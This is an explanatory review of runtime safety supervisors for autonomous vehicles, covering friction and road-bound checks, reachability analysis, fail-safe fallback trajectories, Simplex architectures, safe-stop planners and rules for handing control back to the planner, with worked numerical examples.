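*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) describes a trajectory supervisor built for the planner of a driverless race car. The paper reports that earlier checking methods focused on selected hazards, such as collisions with moving objects. A collision-free trajectory can still be dangerous if it needs more grip than the tyres can provide.

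To find the other hazards, they drew a diagram of the car and its surroundings, including the road, fixed objects and other road users. For each connection between the car and another part of the diagram, they asked what could go wrong there and make driving unsafe. This gave six criteria for a safe trajectory:

- The car has perceived all objects correctly.
- The car never initiates contact with an object or another road user.
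- The trajectory matches the car's real position.
- It stays within the friction limit.
- It respects the car's own limits, such as its turning circle, engine power and brakes.
- It obeys the applicable rules, which may be traffic law or race regulations.

Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure cannot guarantee a complete list. Their supervisor sits between the planner and the controller, and trajectories have no other route to the controller. It rates a trajectory unsafe as soon as one check fails.

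### Data, grip and road bounds

The first three checks don't require predicting traffic. In the race-car design, the inputs must follow a fixed format, and the trajectory must contain a point close to the car's measured position. If there is no such point, the planner may have started from the wrong place, and the remaining checks would apply to a path the car is not on.

The supervisor cannot check whether the list of objects it receives is complete. Stahl and colleagues assume the list is correct and leave verifying it to another part of the system. In their case, this assumption relied on radio messages between vehicles and their surroundings.

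The friction check combines braking and cornering, because both use the same grip. Let a be the acceleration or braking along the path, v the speed and κ the curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. Let μ be the friction coefficient of the road and g the acceleration due to gravity. At every point, the trajectory must satisfy

√(a² + (v²κ)²) ≤ μg.

Stahl and colleagues write this in terms of forces, but the car's mass cancels out because they ignore the extra grip from aerodynamic downforce.

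Suppose the car takes a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 20 metres per second while braking at 5 metres per second squared. Cornering alone requires 8 metres per second squared, and the combined demand is about 9.4. On a dry road where μ is 0.9, the limit is 8.8, so the supervisor rejects the trajectory, although the tyres could handle either the braking or the cornering alone. If rain reduces μ to 0.5, the limit falls to 4.9, and the car can take the bend at no more than about 15.7 metres per second. The supervisor therefore needs an estimate of the grip. Stahl and colleagues assume that the perception system supplies it and suggest always underestimating it.

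The check of the road bounds has to use the car's outline, because a corner can leave the road while the centre is still well inside. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how far a car of length L and width W extends to each side when it points at an angle ψ to the road:

(L/2)|sin ψ| + (W/2)|cos ψ|.

A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide extends 0.9 metres to each side of its centre when it drives straight, and almost 1.3 metres when it is angled 10 degrees to the lane. If the car is in the centre of a lane 3.6 metres wide, that angle reduces the room on each side from 0.9 metres to about 0.5.

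### One predicted future or every legal one

A supervisor can check for collisions with fixed objects just by searching along the path for overlaps. Moving road users are harder to check because their future positions depend on decisions they have not yet made. Many planners predict the most likely motion of each road user and look for a trajectory that avoids it. Pek and colleagues point out that such a trajectory is safe only if everyone moves as predicted.

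Reachability analysis encloses every motion that is possible under stated limits. For each road user, the supervisor starts with all the positions and speeds that are consistent with the measurement errors. It then calculates every place that the road user could occupy at each later time t, which forms the occupancy set O(t). The supervisor calculates a similar set, O_ego(t), for its own car, allowing for sensor noise and for small departures from the planned path. The trajectory is collision-free if

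O_ego(t) ∩ O(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to the end of the trajectory.

In words, at no moment do the two sets overlap.

For example, suppose another car is travelling at 25 metres per second and may brake or accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared, the limit that Pek and colleagues use for vehicles. The table shows how far along the road it could be. The last column adds the assumption that the driver stops accelerating at 30 metres per second.

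| Time from now | Constant speed | Any acceleration up to the limit | With a top speed of 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 25 m | 21–29 m | 21–28 m |
| 2 seconds | 50 m | 34–66 m | 34–58 m |
| 3 seconds | 75 m | 39–111 m | 39–88 m |

A trajectory that crosses the other car's lane at the 60-metre mark after three seconds stays well clear of the position given by the single prediction. But it fails reachability analysis, because the other driver might brake, and the car could then be at the 60-metre mark at that moment.

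The predicted sets grow quickly, and over a long period they can block the whole road. Pek and colleagues keep them smaller by assuming at first that all road users obey certain traffic rules, such as not driving backwards in a lane or changing to a lane meant for oncoming traffic. If a road user breaks a rule, the supervisor stops assuming that they will obey it and predicts a larger set. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already tried this general approach in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

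Between these two extremes, a planner can prepare for a few distinct futures. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners whose trajectories share an initial stretch and then branch. One branch might apply if a vehicle cuts in and another if it does not, so the car can wait to see which happens with a suitable response ready for either. This is usually less cautious than allowing for every possible motion, but the plan protects the car only in the futures the designers included.

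### The fail-safe argument

Even a supervisor that considers every legal motion would intervene constantly if it had to approve the planner's whole trajectory. Something could usually go wrong several seconds ahead. Pek and colleagues therefore verify only the first part of the trajectory, together with a fallback that begins where that part ends. The cycle works as follows:

1. The car begins with a verified fallback. A parked car, for example, can stay parked.
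2. While the car drives one segment, the planner proposes the next.
3. The supervisor computes a fallback trajectory that starts at the end of the proposed segment. It checks the segment and the fallback together, as a single trajectory.
4. If the check succeeds in time, the car drives the new segment, and the new fallback replaces the old one in memory.
5. If the check fails or does not finish, the car follows the old fallback, which starts exactly where the current segment ends.

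Suppose each segment lasts half a second, and at 10.0 seconds the car starts a segment with a stored fallback that brakes from 10.5 seconds. At 10.2 seconds a van legally moves into the lane ahead, and the supervisor cannot find a safe way to continue, so the car starts to brake at 10.5 seconds. The fallback still works because, before the van moved, the supervisor had checked it against everything the van was allowed to do.

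Safety carries over from cycle to cycle, as in the one-command check that Hsu and colleagues describe. When a segment ends, the car follows either a newly verified trajectory or the remainder of the old one, and both are safe.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Other road users stay within the limits used to calculate the occupancy sets.
- The sensors detect every relevant road user, and their errors stay within known bounds.
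- The car follows the trajectory as closely as the calculation assumes, which may not be true on unexpected ice.
- The fallback ends in a state where the car can safely remain, since the collision check covers only the time up to the end of the trajectory.
- The stored fallback is available even if the computer that checks new trajectories fails, so Pek and colleagues keep it in a redundant memory.

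The assumption about sensors covers road users that nobody can see yet. For example, Zheng and colleagues explain that when the view is blocked, the safe set has to shrink to allow for somebody hidden behind the obstruction. They also find that researchers usually offer formal guarantees for physical hazards but rely on testing for unfamiliar scenes and errors in interpreting a scene.

To avoid braking earlier than necessary, Pek and colleagues search for the latest point on the planned trajectory from which a fallback still exists. They then use optimisation to find the fallback with the gentlest changes in acceleration. The fallback can leave the lane instead of stopping in it, as in their simulated highway scenario, where it moved the car onto the shoulder.

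### What the race-car supervisor caught

The supervisor built by Stahl and colleagues uses the same rule. In every cycle the planner supplies a driving trajectory and an emergency trajectory that ends at a standstill. If either fails a check, the car follows the last approved emergency trajectory. For moving vehicles, the supervisor uses the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety instead of reachable sets.

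The researchers tested it on 32 artificial critical scenarios, some with deliberately added faults. There is no single correct moment to reject a trajectory that leads towards another car, so they defined a window of acceptable times. The supervisor had to reject the trajectory after the other vehicle came within the race car's braking distance but before a collision became unavoidable under full braking, assuming that the other vehicle kept a constant speed.

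In one scenario, a car overtook the race car and later cut it off. The calculated distances fell below the required minimum twice. Between 0.5 and 1.6 seconds, the race car was slightly in front, and the supervisor accepted the trajectory because race rules make the driver behind responsible. Between 12.4 and 15.0 seconds, the supervisor detected the danger of a crash, as intended. It also classified all the other scenarios correctly, including trajectories that exceeded the friction limit or hit the edge of the track.

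The window makes this result easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose the race car is travelling at 40 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the car ahead holds 30 metres per second. The window opens when the gap is 100 metres and closes when it is about 6 metres. The gap shrinks by 10 metres per second, so the supervisor has more than nine seconds to reject the trajectory and still pass the test. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that they chose generous windows.

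The supervisor was also run on recordings from a full-size race car. It rejected nothing, as expected, because the car had driven stably and kept its distance from other vehicles. This test shows that the supervisor can avoid false alarms in cautious driving, and the scenarios show that it can catch known kinds of fault. Neither measures how often it would miss faults of an unknown kind.

### A test in Munich traffic

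In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues applied online verification to city driving, where cars share the road with cyclists and pedestrians, and tested it in critical situations recorded in real traffic. According to the Technical University of Munich's press release about the study, *The accident preventers* (2020), the data came from test drives with an automated vehicle in Munich, and the researchers used it to build a virtual test environment.

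In one test, the planner had no information about other road users, so the supervisor had to prevent every collision by rejecting the planner's proposals and supplying fallbacks. The car still drove only safe trajectories. This is a much harder test for a supervisor than recordings of a cautious driver, because the planner would regularly drive into people if nothing stopped it.

The supervisor looked three to six seconds ahead. The researchers made the calculation fast enough by using simplified models in which road users can move more freely than in reality. The resulting sets of possible movements are larger than necessary but still include every movement a real road user could make, so the simplification makes the supervisor more cautious but not less safe.

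According to the press release, the software evaluates sensor data every millisecond, but the release gives no measured time for a complete check. In a later article, Pek and Althoff wrote that existing online verification was still too slow for planners that produce 20 or more trajectories a second. At that rate, the supervisor has at most 50 milliseconds to check each one.

Pek and colleagues guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, provided that other road users do only what traffic rules allow. As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the car can still be in an accident that someone else causes. A news release on the study, *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*, also says that the method works only if human drivers obey the law. After detecting a violation, the supervisor can predict a larger set of possible movements for that driver,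 but someone who runs a red light may by then be too close to avoid.

The researchers conclude that the technique could drastically reduce the number of accidents. Their tests support the claim that it rejects unsafe trajectories in difficult situations, but do not measure an accident rate, which would also depend on perception errors and on how often other people break the rules. Recorded road users also cannot react when the car takes a different path from the original drive.

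### Accepting an unverified fallback

The original Simplex architecture requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. The fail-safe argument needs only a check that the fallback trajectory stored for the current moment is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use this to allow both the main and fallback controllers to be unverified.

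At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the fallback controller adds further commands to form a sequence that should bring the system to safety. A trusted decision module checks the sequence. If the sequence passes, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it fails, the module carries out the next command from the sequence it has already stored.

The supervisor checks whether the planned sequence of commands is permanently safe. A sequence is permanently safe if the system stays within its limits while it carries out the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever, under every disturbance the model allows. For a car, the last command can be to stay stopped.

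Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The main controller proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for a one-second step, and the fallback controller adds full braking to a standstill. The car would cover 11 metres while accelerating and 14.4 while braking. The total of 25.4 metres is less than 30, so the module accepts the sequence, accelerates the car and stores the braking commands.

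The car is now 19 metres from the wall and travelling at 12 metres per second. The main controller proposes accelerating again, and a programming error makes the fallback controller add braking too gentle to stop the car in time. The module rejects the sequence and applies the stored braking, which the fallback controller had computed correctly earlier. The car stops 4.6 metres from the wall. The module also applies the stored braking if the fallback controller crashes or the check takes too long.

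Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that it starts with a permanently safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every new sequence would meet these conditions, so they also prove when the main controller keeps control. It does so if each of its commands leaves some safe continuation, the fallback controller finds such a continuation whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Under the first proof's assumptions, a poor fallback controller cannot cause a crash, but it can cause needless interventions.

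Black-Box Simplex does work during the drive that would otherwise be done at the design stage. Its decision module needs an accurate model of the system and enough computing power to check each sequence. In one demonstration, neural networks guided 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the researchers used geometric arguments to show that they would stay safe indefinitely after each sequence ended.

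### Learned controllers on a 1/10-scale car

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested reachability analysis on a one-tenth-scale model racing car, steered in turn by four learned controllers. One controller used camera images, and the others used distances from lidar, a laser sensor. Two had learned by imitating another controller, and two by trial and error, with a reward for progress around the track. None was trained with obstacles.

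Twenty times a second, the supervisor assumes the car will hold its present command for a short time and calculates a series of boxes that contain every state the car could reach in that time. If a box touches an obstacle or the edge of the track, a separate safety controller takes over.

The algorithm quickly produces a rough enclosure and then refines it for as long as time allows. Even the rough enclosure contains every state the car can reach, so the supervisor always has a valid answer at its deadline. But a rougher enclosure has larger boxes, which are more likely to touch an obstacle that the car would miss.

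Musau and colleagues report that the car safely passed obstacles unfamiliar to the learned controllers, both in simulation and on hardware. They also moved controllers trained in simulation to the physical car without further training, which is a useful test for a supervisor because it often produces poor or dangerous driving.

The conditions were still much simpler than those on a public road. The obstacles did not move, the surroundings were known in advance, and the model of the car's motion was accurate mainly below 5 metres per second. The check examines what happens if the car holds its present command. Unlike the fail-safe argument, it does not verify a particular escape trajectory, so the protection also depends on the safety controller finding a way past the obstacle from wherever it takes over.

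Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, extended the method to moving opponents and raced two of the model cars. They calculated reachable sets for the car and its opponents, assuming that each opponent would keep its speed and direction for a short time. An opponent's set can account for uncertainty about its current position, but an opponent that suddenly brakes or swerves can end up outside the set.

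### A supervisor that searches for a way out

A supervisor can also check whether a safe continuation exists by trying to plan one. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller repeatedly calculates the best sequence of commands for a short period ahead, subject to limits. Nezami, Männel and colleagues (2022), in *A Safe Control Architecture Based on a Model Predictive Control Supervisor*, use MPC to check the commands of another controller, which could be a neural network or a person.

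The supervisor first predicts the state the car would be in one step after carrying out the proposed command. It then searches for a sequence of N further commands that would keep the car on the road and away from obstacles from that state. If it finds one, it allows the proposed command and saves the first command of the sequence as a backup. If the solver proves that no such sequence exists, the supervisor blocks the proposed command and applies the backup saved in the previous step. A second MPC then takes control.

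This design stores only one backup command, whereas Pek and colleagues store a whole trajectory. After the first step, the car depends on the second MPC to find the rest of the escape. The search also looks only N steps ahead, so the supervisor may approve a command after which every path leads towards an obstacle just beyond that range.

A supervisor can also make mistakes because its model of the car is simplified. Nezami and colleagues simulated a passenger car avoiding obstacles at about 10 metres per second. To keep the calculation manageable, their supervisor used a linear model with constant speed, although a real car's response to steering is not linear. The supervisor may therefore approve a command that leads to a collision, because the car cannot closely enough follow the path the supervisor found around an obstacle.

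Nezami and colleagues estimated the model's errors by experiment and enlarged the obstacles in the supervisor's calculation to allow for them. If a car and an obstacle are each 1.8 metres wide, their centres must be at least 1.8 metres apart sideways as the car passes. Adding half a metre for model error raises this to 2.3 metres. If the road only allows the centres to be 2.2 metres apart, the supervisor will find no way past, even though a car that followed its path accurately would fit.

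Enlarging the obstacles therefore leads to fewer missed dangers but more false alarms. The timing of the alarm involves the same tradeoff, because the car cannot avoid a violation if the alarm comes too late for the backup to react, but the intervention may be unnecessary if it comes much earlier than that. An error limit found by experiment holds only under similar conditions, as with the braking error in the Munich cruise control.

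### A check without a formal guarantee

Mo and colleagues designed a controller that adapts its driving to a passenger's preferences for speed, comfort and avoiding motion sickness. Its planner plans ten seconds ahead and weighs the risk of collision alongside several other factors. A strong preference for speed could therefore partly outweigh that risk, so the researchers added a separate supervisor.

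Every quarter of a second, the supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of the planned trajectory. The car must stay within the road bounds and outside an oval safety zone around each of the other vehicles, based on that vehicle's predicted motion. If the trajectory fails, the supervisor tries a fixed set of steering and acceleration commands and chooses the safe one that changes the car's speed and heading least. If none is safe, it picks the command that delays the predicted violation longest, much as Li and colleagues' governor does.

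Mo and colleagues state that this check is not a formal safety guarantee, because it depends on how the surrounding vehicles are predicted to move. It also falls short of a guarantee because it looks only 1.5 seconds ahead. At the controller's top speed of 25 metres per second, the car travels 37.5 metres in that time, but it needs about 78 metres to stop at its braking limit of 4 metres per second squared. If a stationary vehicle is 60 metres ahead, a trajectory that holds the car's speed passes the check, although braking alone can no longer prevent a crash and the car would have to change lanes. A supervisor that followed the fail-safe argument would require a verified fallback that lasts until the car has stopped.

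The complete system had no collisions in simulation. During learning, the supervisor rejected the planner's proposal in 1.621 per cent of the time steps, or about one step every 15 seconds on average. The simulated road was a straight three-lane highway with 18 other vehicles. The simulator controlled these vehicles with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers follow one another, and the planner predicted their movements with the same model. The predictions were therefore much more accurate than they would be for human drivers, so the tests provide little evidence of what the supervisor would do when a prediction is wrong.

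## What happens after a rejection, and when does the planner regain control?

In most of the examples so far, the car has braked after a rejection. Full braking gives the shortest stopping distance, but it can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and another driver follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. The driver takes one second to react and can then brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the car brakes at 8, it stops in 25 metres while the driver needs about 53, so the driver hits it. If the car brakes at 4 instead, the gap shrinks by at most 6 metres.

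The gentler stop takes 50 metres and is the better choice if the road ahead is clear for that distance. Althoff and Lösch found that drivers in Los Angeles traffic often follow too closely for the harder stop to be safe.

Where the vehicle stops also matters, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit minutes later. In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019) therefore say that an automated vehicle that cannot complete its trip should stop outside the active lanes if possible. Their aim is a minimal risk condition, a stopped or otherwise stable state that the vehicle seeks when it cannot continue.

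### An order of fallbacks

Combining these considerations with the fail-safe argument gives an order of preference:

1. Follow the last verified plan, which has already passed the supervisor's checks.
2. Stop beside the road or somewhere else outside the traffic lanes.
3. Make an emergency stop in the lane.

If the car follows the last verified plan after a rejection, the planner has time to propose an acceptable new one, and the car may never need to stop. But the verified plan is valid only while the assumptions used to check it hold. If the car loses track of its position, for example, it may need to find a new place to stop. Following the stored plan and stopping can also overlap, since the plan may already lead to the shoulder.

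The best stopping place depends on the situation. *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle* (Krook, Kianfar and Fabian, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle whose GPS fails on an otherwise empty, low-speed road. The vehicle might drive off the road if it continued, so stopping in the lane is the minimal risk condition.

### A library of stopping trajectories

Krook, Svensson and colleagues built their supervisor for the Research Concept Vehicle, an electric test vehicle at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The vehicle had to drive itself from one car park to another.

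The vehicle used two path planners for the trip. One searched a map for the shortest route by road and followed the centre of the lane. The other found paths through the car parks, where it only had to avoid obstacles and stay within the vehicle's turning limits. The supervisor requested paths from both planners, joined the paths and sent them to a trajectory planner, which added the speeds.

A separate safe-stop planner handled failures. To save time during the drive, the researchers did much of its work in advance. They set out a grid of starting states and a grid of stopping states that covered the places the vehicle could reach. For each pair, they looked for the best trajectory that the vehicle could physically drive, and they stored every one they found in a library. During a drive, the safe-stop planner works in three steps:

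1. It selects the trajectories that suit the current speed.
2. It discards any that would hit an obstacle on a map of the space around the vehicle.
3. It gives each remaining trajectory a cost, based on where the trajectory ends and how long it takes, and picks the one with the lowest cost.

The safe-stop planner can be tuned to rank a stop on the shoulder after six seconds above a stop in the lane after three. If it finds no trajectory, the supervisor makes the controller brake as hard as possible. Krook and colleagues consider this safer than driving on with a critical failure, even though the vehicle may stop in a dangerous place.

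This supervisor's main task is to put the vehicle into the right mode. It acts when the GPS fails or a path planner reports that it cannot find a path. Unlike the supervisors in the previous section, it does not check whether a planned trajectory is dangerous.

### What the model checker proved

The researchers wrote seven requirements in linear temporal logic. It has the same "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) operators as the logic used for the headway rule, but no time limits. Two of the requirements are

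G( sensor failure → F( safe stop or emergency stop ) )

G F( speed = 0 ).

The upper formula means that whenever the sensor fails, the vehicle eventually makes a safe stop or an emergency stop. The lower one means that, at any point in the run, the vehicle is stationary or will be later, so it cannot drive forever. Neither sets a deadline, so a vehicle could drive for another ten minutes after its GPS failed before stopping and still satisfy both.

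The researchers checked the requirements with SPIN, a model checker, which explores every state that a model can reach and either confirms a requirement or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. They translated the supervisor into SPIN's language by hand and added simple models of the other components.

SPIN confirmed all seven requirements in a total of 247 seconds. The most demanding check covered about 127 million transitions between states. The researchers also tested the claim that the vehicle never reaches its destination, which they hoped was false. SPIN refuted it in 0.6 seconds. This ruled out a model in which every trip failed, which might still have satisfied the other requirements.

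The proof depends on several assumptions about the rest of the vehicle:

- The localisation software detects and reports a GPS failure.
- The trajectory planner can always stop the vehicle at the end of a path.
- The safe-stop planner can stop the vehicle unless it reports a failure.
- The emergency brake always works.
- The controller keeps the vehicle within a fixed distance of its trajectory.

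The model represents the vehicle's motion only along its path. The proof therefore shows that the supervisor chooses the right mode, but not that the vehicle avoids collisions. Krook and colleagues note that the other components are generally harder to verify formally than the supervisor.

### The GPS-failure tests

The team then simulated a GPS failure while the vehicle was driving along a road. In Gazebo, a robot simulator, the vehicle promptly stopped outside the active lanes. In an experiment with the real vehicle, it stopped in the safest position it could reach beside the road.

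The paper shows one drive in each setting and does not give the number of runs. The drives show that the software works on a real vehicle, but not how often a safe stop succeeds. The success rate matters because the proof guarantees only that the supervisor requests a safe stop when it should. If obstacles block every trajectory in the library at that moment, the vehicle brakes and will probably stop in a lane.

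To reduce this risk, the researchers suggest storing emergency manoeuvres for use when the safe-stop planner finds no new one. They leave open how to detect all the hazards that should trigger a safe stop and how to guarantee a safe stop after a brake or steering actuator fails.

### Generating the supervisor automatically

SPIN checks an existing supervisor, whereas a synthesis tool generates one from the requirements and a model of the vehicle. In the 2020 follow-up, Krook and colleagues tried two synthesis tools on the same problem.

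Supremica uses Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory. It starts with everything the system could do and removes whatever would break a requirement or lead to a dead end. The other tool, TuLiP, treats the problem as a game between the supervisor and its surroundings. It looks for a strategy that meets the requirements for any behavior of the surroundings that the stated assumptions allow.

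The published results cover the last part of the trip, from the road to the parking space. Supremica and TuLiP each needed less than a second. Supremica's supervisor had 116 states and allowed every action that met the requirements, so engineers would have to add a program to choose among them. TuLiP's supervisor had 73 states and chose the actions itself.

The team wanted to allow emergency braking only when no safe stop was available, because hard braking is less safe and leaves the vehicle in a less safe place. Their formula omitted that condition, and both tools, Supremica and TuLiP, followed the requirements as written. Supremica's supervisor allowed either response after a sensor failure, so the researchers could spot the error by inspecting the supervisor. TuLiP's supervisor happened to use the safe stop, which hid the error.

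At one stage, TuLiP also produced a supervisor that stopped the vehicle by deleting its path, which ignored the distance a moving vehicle needs to stop. The researchers had to add a requirement to rule this out. They modelled the vehicle only as "driving" or "stopped", because including its position along paths of different lengths would have made the calculation too large.

Synthesis can therefore remove programming errors, but engineers still have to check the requirements for errors. If the requirements contradict one another, the tools return an empty result, which does little to help engineers find the conflict. The team did not report a test drive with either generated supervisor.

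### Why one threshold is not enough

After a safe stop or an emergency stop, the KTH vehicle stays where it is until somebody repairs it and restarts the software. In the original Simplex architecture, the unverified controller also stayed off after issuing an unrecoverable command until a person turned it back on, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019).

Keeping the planner locked out after a rejection makes sense if a sensor has failed, but after one bad command it may needlessly end the trip or leave the car with a fallback that drives poorly. Still, the supervisor should not return control as soon as the car's state is recoverable, because the state may be so close to the boundary of the recoverable region that the supervisor would reject the planner's next command.

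Suppose the supervisor checks the gap to the vehicle ahead every tenth of a second, takes over when the gap is less than 30 metres, and returns control to the planner once it is 30 metres or more. The planner closes the gap at 2 metres per second, and the fallback widens it at the same rate. A gap of 29.9 metres then grows to 30.1 under the fallback and shrinks back to 29.9 under the planner, so control switches between them ten times a second.

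If control returns only at 40 metres, the fallback drives for about five seconds and then the planner drives for about five. This use of two thresholds, called hysteresis, slows the switching but does not end it, because the planner still drives too close. To end it, engineers must either change the planner or make the supervisor account for what the planner will do after it regains control.

### Retraining before the return

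Phan and colleagues tested Neural Simplex on a simulated rover, a small robot that had to reach a target among fixed obstacles. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback controller took over if the next command would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. The planner regained control when every obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The rover can travel the extra 0.4 metres in five time steps, so the supervisor would not have to take over again for at least the next four steps.

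Under another return rule, the supervisor simulates the learned controller from the current state and returns control if the simulation runs for a set time without a rejection. Phan and colleagues used this rule for an inverted pendulum and for an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Under either rule, the supervisor keeps checking every command after it returns control, so a poor return rule can cause needless switching but cannot make the system unsafe.

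While the fallback is in control, Neural Simplex also retrains the neural network that lost control. At each step the network proposes a command, and the software simulates its effect instead of having the rover carry it out. The software uses the result for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). An unrecoverable command receives a large penalty.

The network learns from its own commands, not the fallback's, because copying the fallback could make it perform just as poorly. Copying was also less safe in a test with the pendulum. Networks trained with the fallback's commands in place of their own bad ones issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their bad commands issued none.

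For the rover, the supervisor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting positions.

| Outcome without a supervisor | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Issued an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Three million additional steps of ordinary training helped much less than retraining, perhaps because retraining concentrates on situations that the network actually meets. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the result does not show that a car would improve as much in traffic. The network still failed in eight runs, so it needed a supervisor.

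### Planning the return

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) leaves the controller unchanged and plans when to return control to it. It handles the two switches differently. The takeover must be fast because the car may be in danger, but the return can wait because the fallback is driving.

In one simulation, a neural network drove a car using three cameras, with a more cautious autopilot as the fallback. A second neural network estimated how fast each controller would drive in the current conditions and how likely it would be to crash, and the supervisor picked the controller with the better score. The researchers trained this second network on 164 hours of simulated driving.

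For the return, the supervisor uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples many possible futures and explores the promising ones further. The futures include changes in weather and traffic, camera faults and the next three stretches of road. For each possible choice of controller, the supervisor calculates

speed score − collision risk − 0.5 × switching penalty.

The penalty grows with the number of switches already made. It applies only to returning control to the planner, so it never discourages the supervisor from taking over. Fixed rules also prevent the planner from regaining control at junctions, on roundabouts and during lane changes.

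Luo and colleagues reported results from 30 runs of each design on each of four tracks in the CARLA simulator. The camera-based controller alone was the fastest on three tracks, but it never completed the busy downtown track. The dynamic strategy had competitive travel times and a median safety score of 1, the maximum, on every track. Half of that score depends on how much of the route the car completes, and the rest on avoiding collisions with vehicles and other objects.

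A traditional Simplex design that never returned control to the planner was the safest of the switching designs. Another design returned control whenever the immediate score favoured doing so, and switched much more often than the dynamic strategy when the cameras worked normally.

The researchers also permanently blocked the centre camera at a random moment. When the camera-based controller drove alone, it then crashed every time. The dynamic strategy kept its median score of 1 and was faster on every track than the autopilot or the traditional Simplex design. A median of 1 means that at least half the runs were perfect, but others may have included collisions.

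The next table shows how the amount of searching affected the return decision.

| Simulations per decision | Time per decision | Average travel time | Average safety score | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 s | 235 s | 0.95 | 6.25 |
| 500 | 0.94 s | 197 s | 1 | 5.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.64 s | 232 s | 1 | 5.00 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 231 s | 1 | 3.33 |

Longer searches led to fewer switches, and the shortest search had the worst safety score. Travel time did not improve steadily, so chance may explain some of the differences. A car at 20 metres per second travels about 19 metres during the 500-simulation search. That delay would be long for a takeover but is acceptable for returning control to the planner.

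Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not verifiable. They expect engineers to add a verified takeover rule before using it in a real vehicle, but their tests relied on the learned estimates alone. A mistaken return of control is therefore more serious than in Neural Simplex, because if the network underestimates the camera-based controller's collision risk, the supervisor may return control too early and then fail to take it back.

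To save computing power, the car runs only one controller at a time, and the other needs a warm-up before it can drive. The warm-up delays a takeover, though it does little harm before control returns to the planner.

### Readmission by repeated checking

A supervisor can also work without a separate rule for returning control to the planner. *AutoAgent0* (2026), from researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three other universities, describes a system that checks every trajectory the planner proposes and has the car follow the best one that passes. After a rejection, the planner regains control once a later proposal passes the same check.

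To pass, a trajectory must score above a threshold for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, keeping its lane and making progress, and must satisfy further rules, such as those about a persistent blockage. If no proposal passes, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses a recovery manoeuvre such as creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. Other software turns the choice into trajectories and checks them. If they fail, the model receives the reasons and can try again, up to three calls in total. If no attempt produces a trajectory that passes, the vehicle brakes.

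In one simulated case, a vehicle blocked the road and the car's first attempts to get past failed. The model, Claude Opus 5, then reversed the car, which made room to pass on the right. A rule that allowed only forward progress would have prevented this.

The researchers added the system's parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned planner. They tested each version on Fail2Drive, a set of CARLA routes with unusual situations.

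| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route | Recoveries triggered per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | None |
| With checks and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 | Not available |
| With improved scene information as well | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20.3 |

Checking trajectories and braking prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because it had no alternative to the rejected trajectories. Better information about the surroundings reduced both missed dangers and needless stops. Even with that information, the system rejected all the planner's proposed trajectories about once every 18 metres. Braking can leave the car facing the same obstacle with the same planner, so the next trajectories may be rejected too.

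With recovery manoeuvres, such rejections occurred about once every 49 metres, and the car completed more routes. But it collided almost three times as often as with braking alone, because moving around an obstacle exposes the car to more danger than waiting behind it. The choice of manoeuvre also matters, since when the system picked manoeuvres at random, the car completed 73 per cent of routes, slightly fewer than with braking, and had 0.210 collisions per route.

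On Fail2Drive, the complete system also raised the success rates of other planners, from 32.0 to 69.0 per cent for UniAD and from 85.0 to 90.3 per cent for BridgeDrive. On NavSafe-∞, another simulated benchmark, success rates for three planners rose by 15 to 33 percentage points, but their comfort scores fell by 17 to 25 points.

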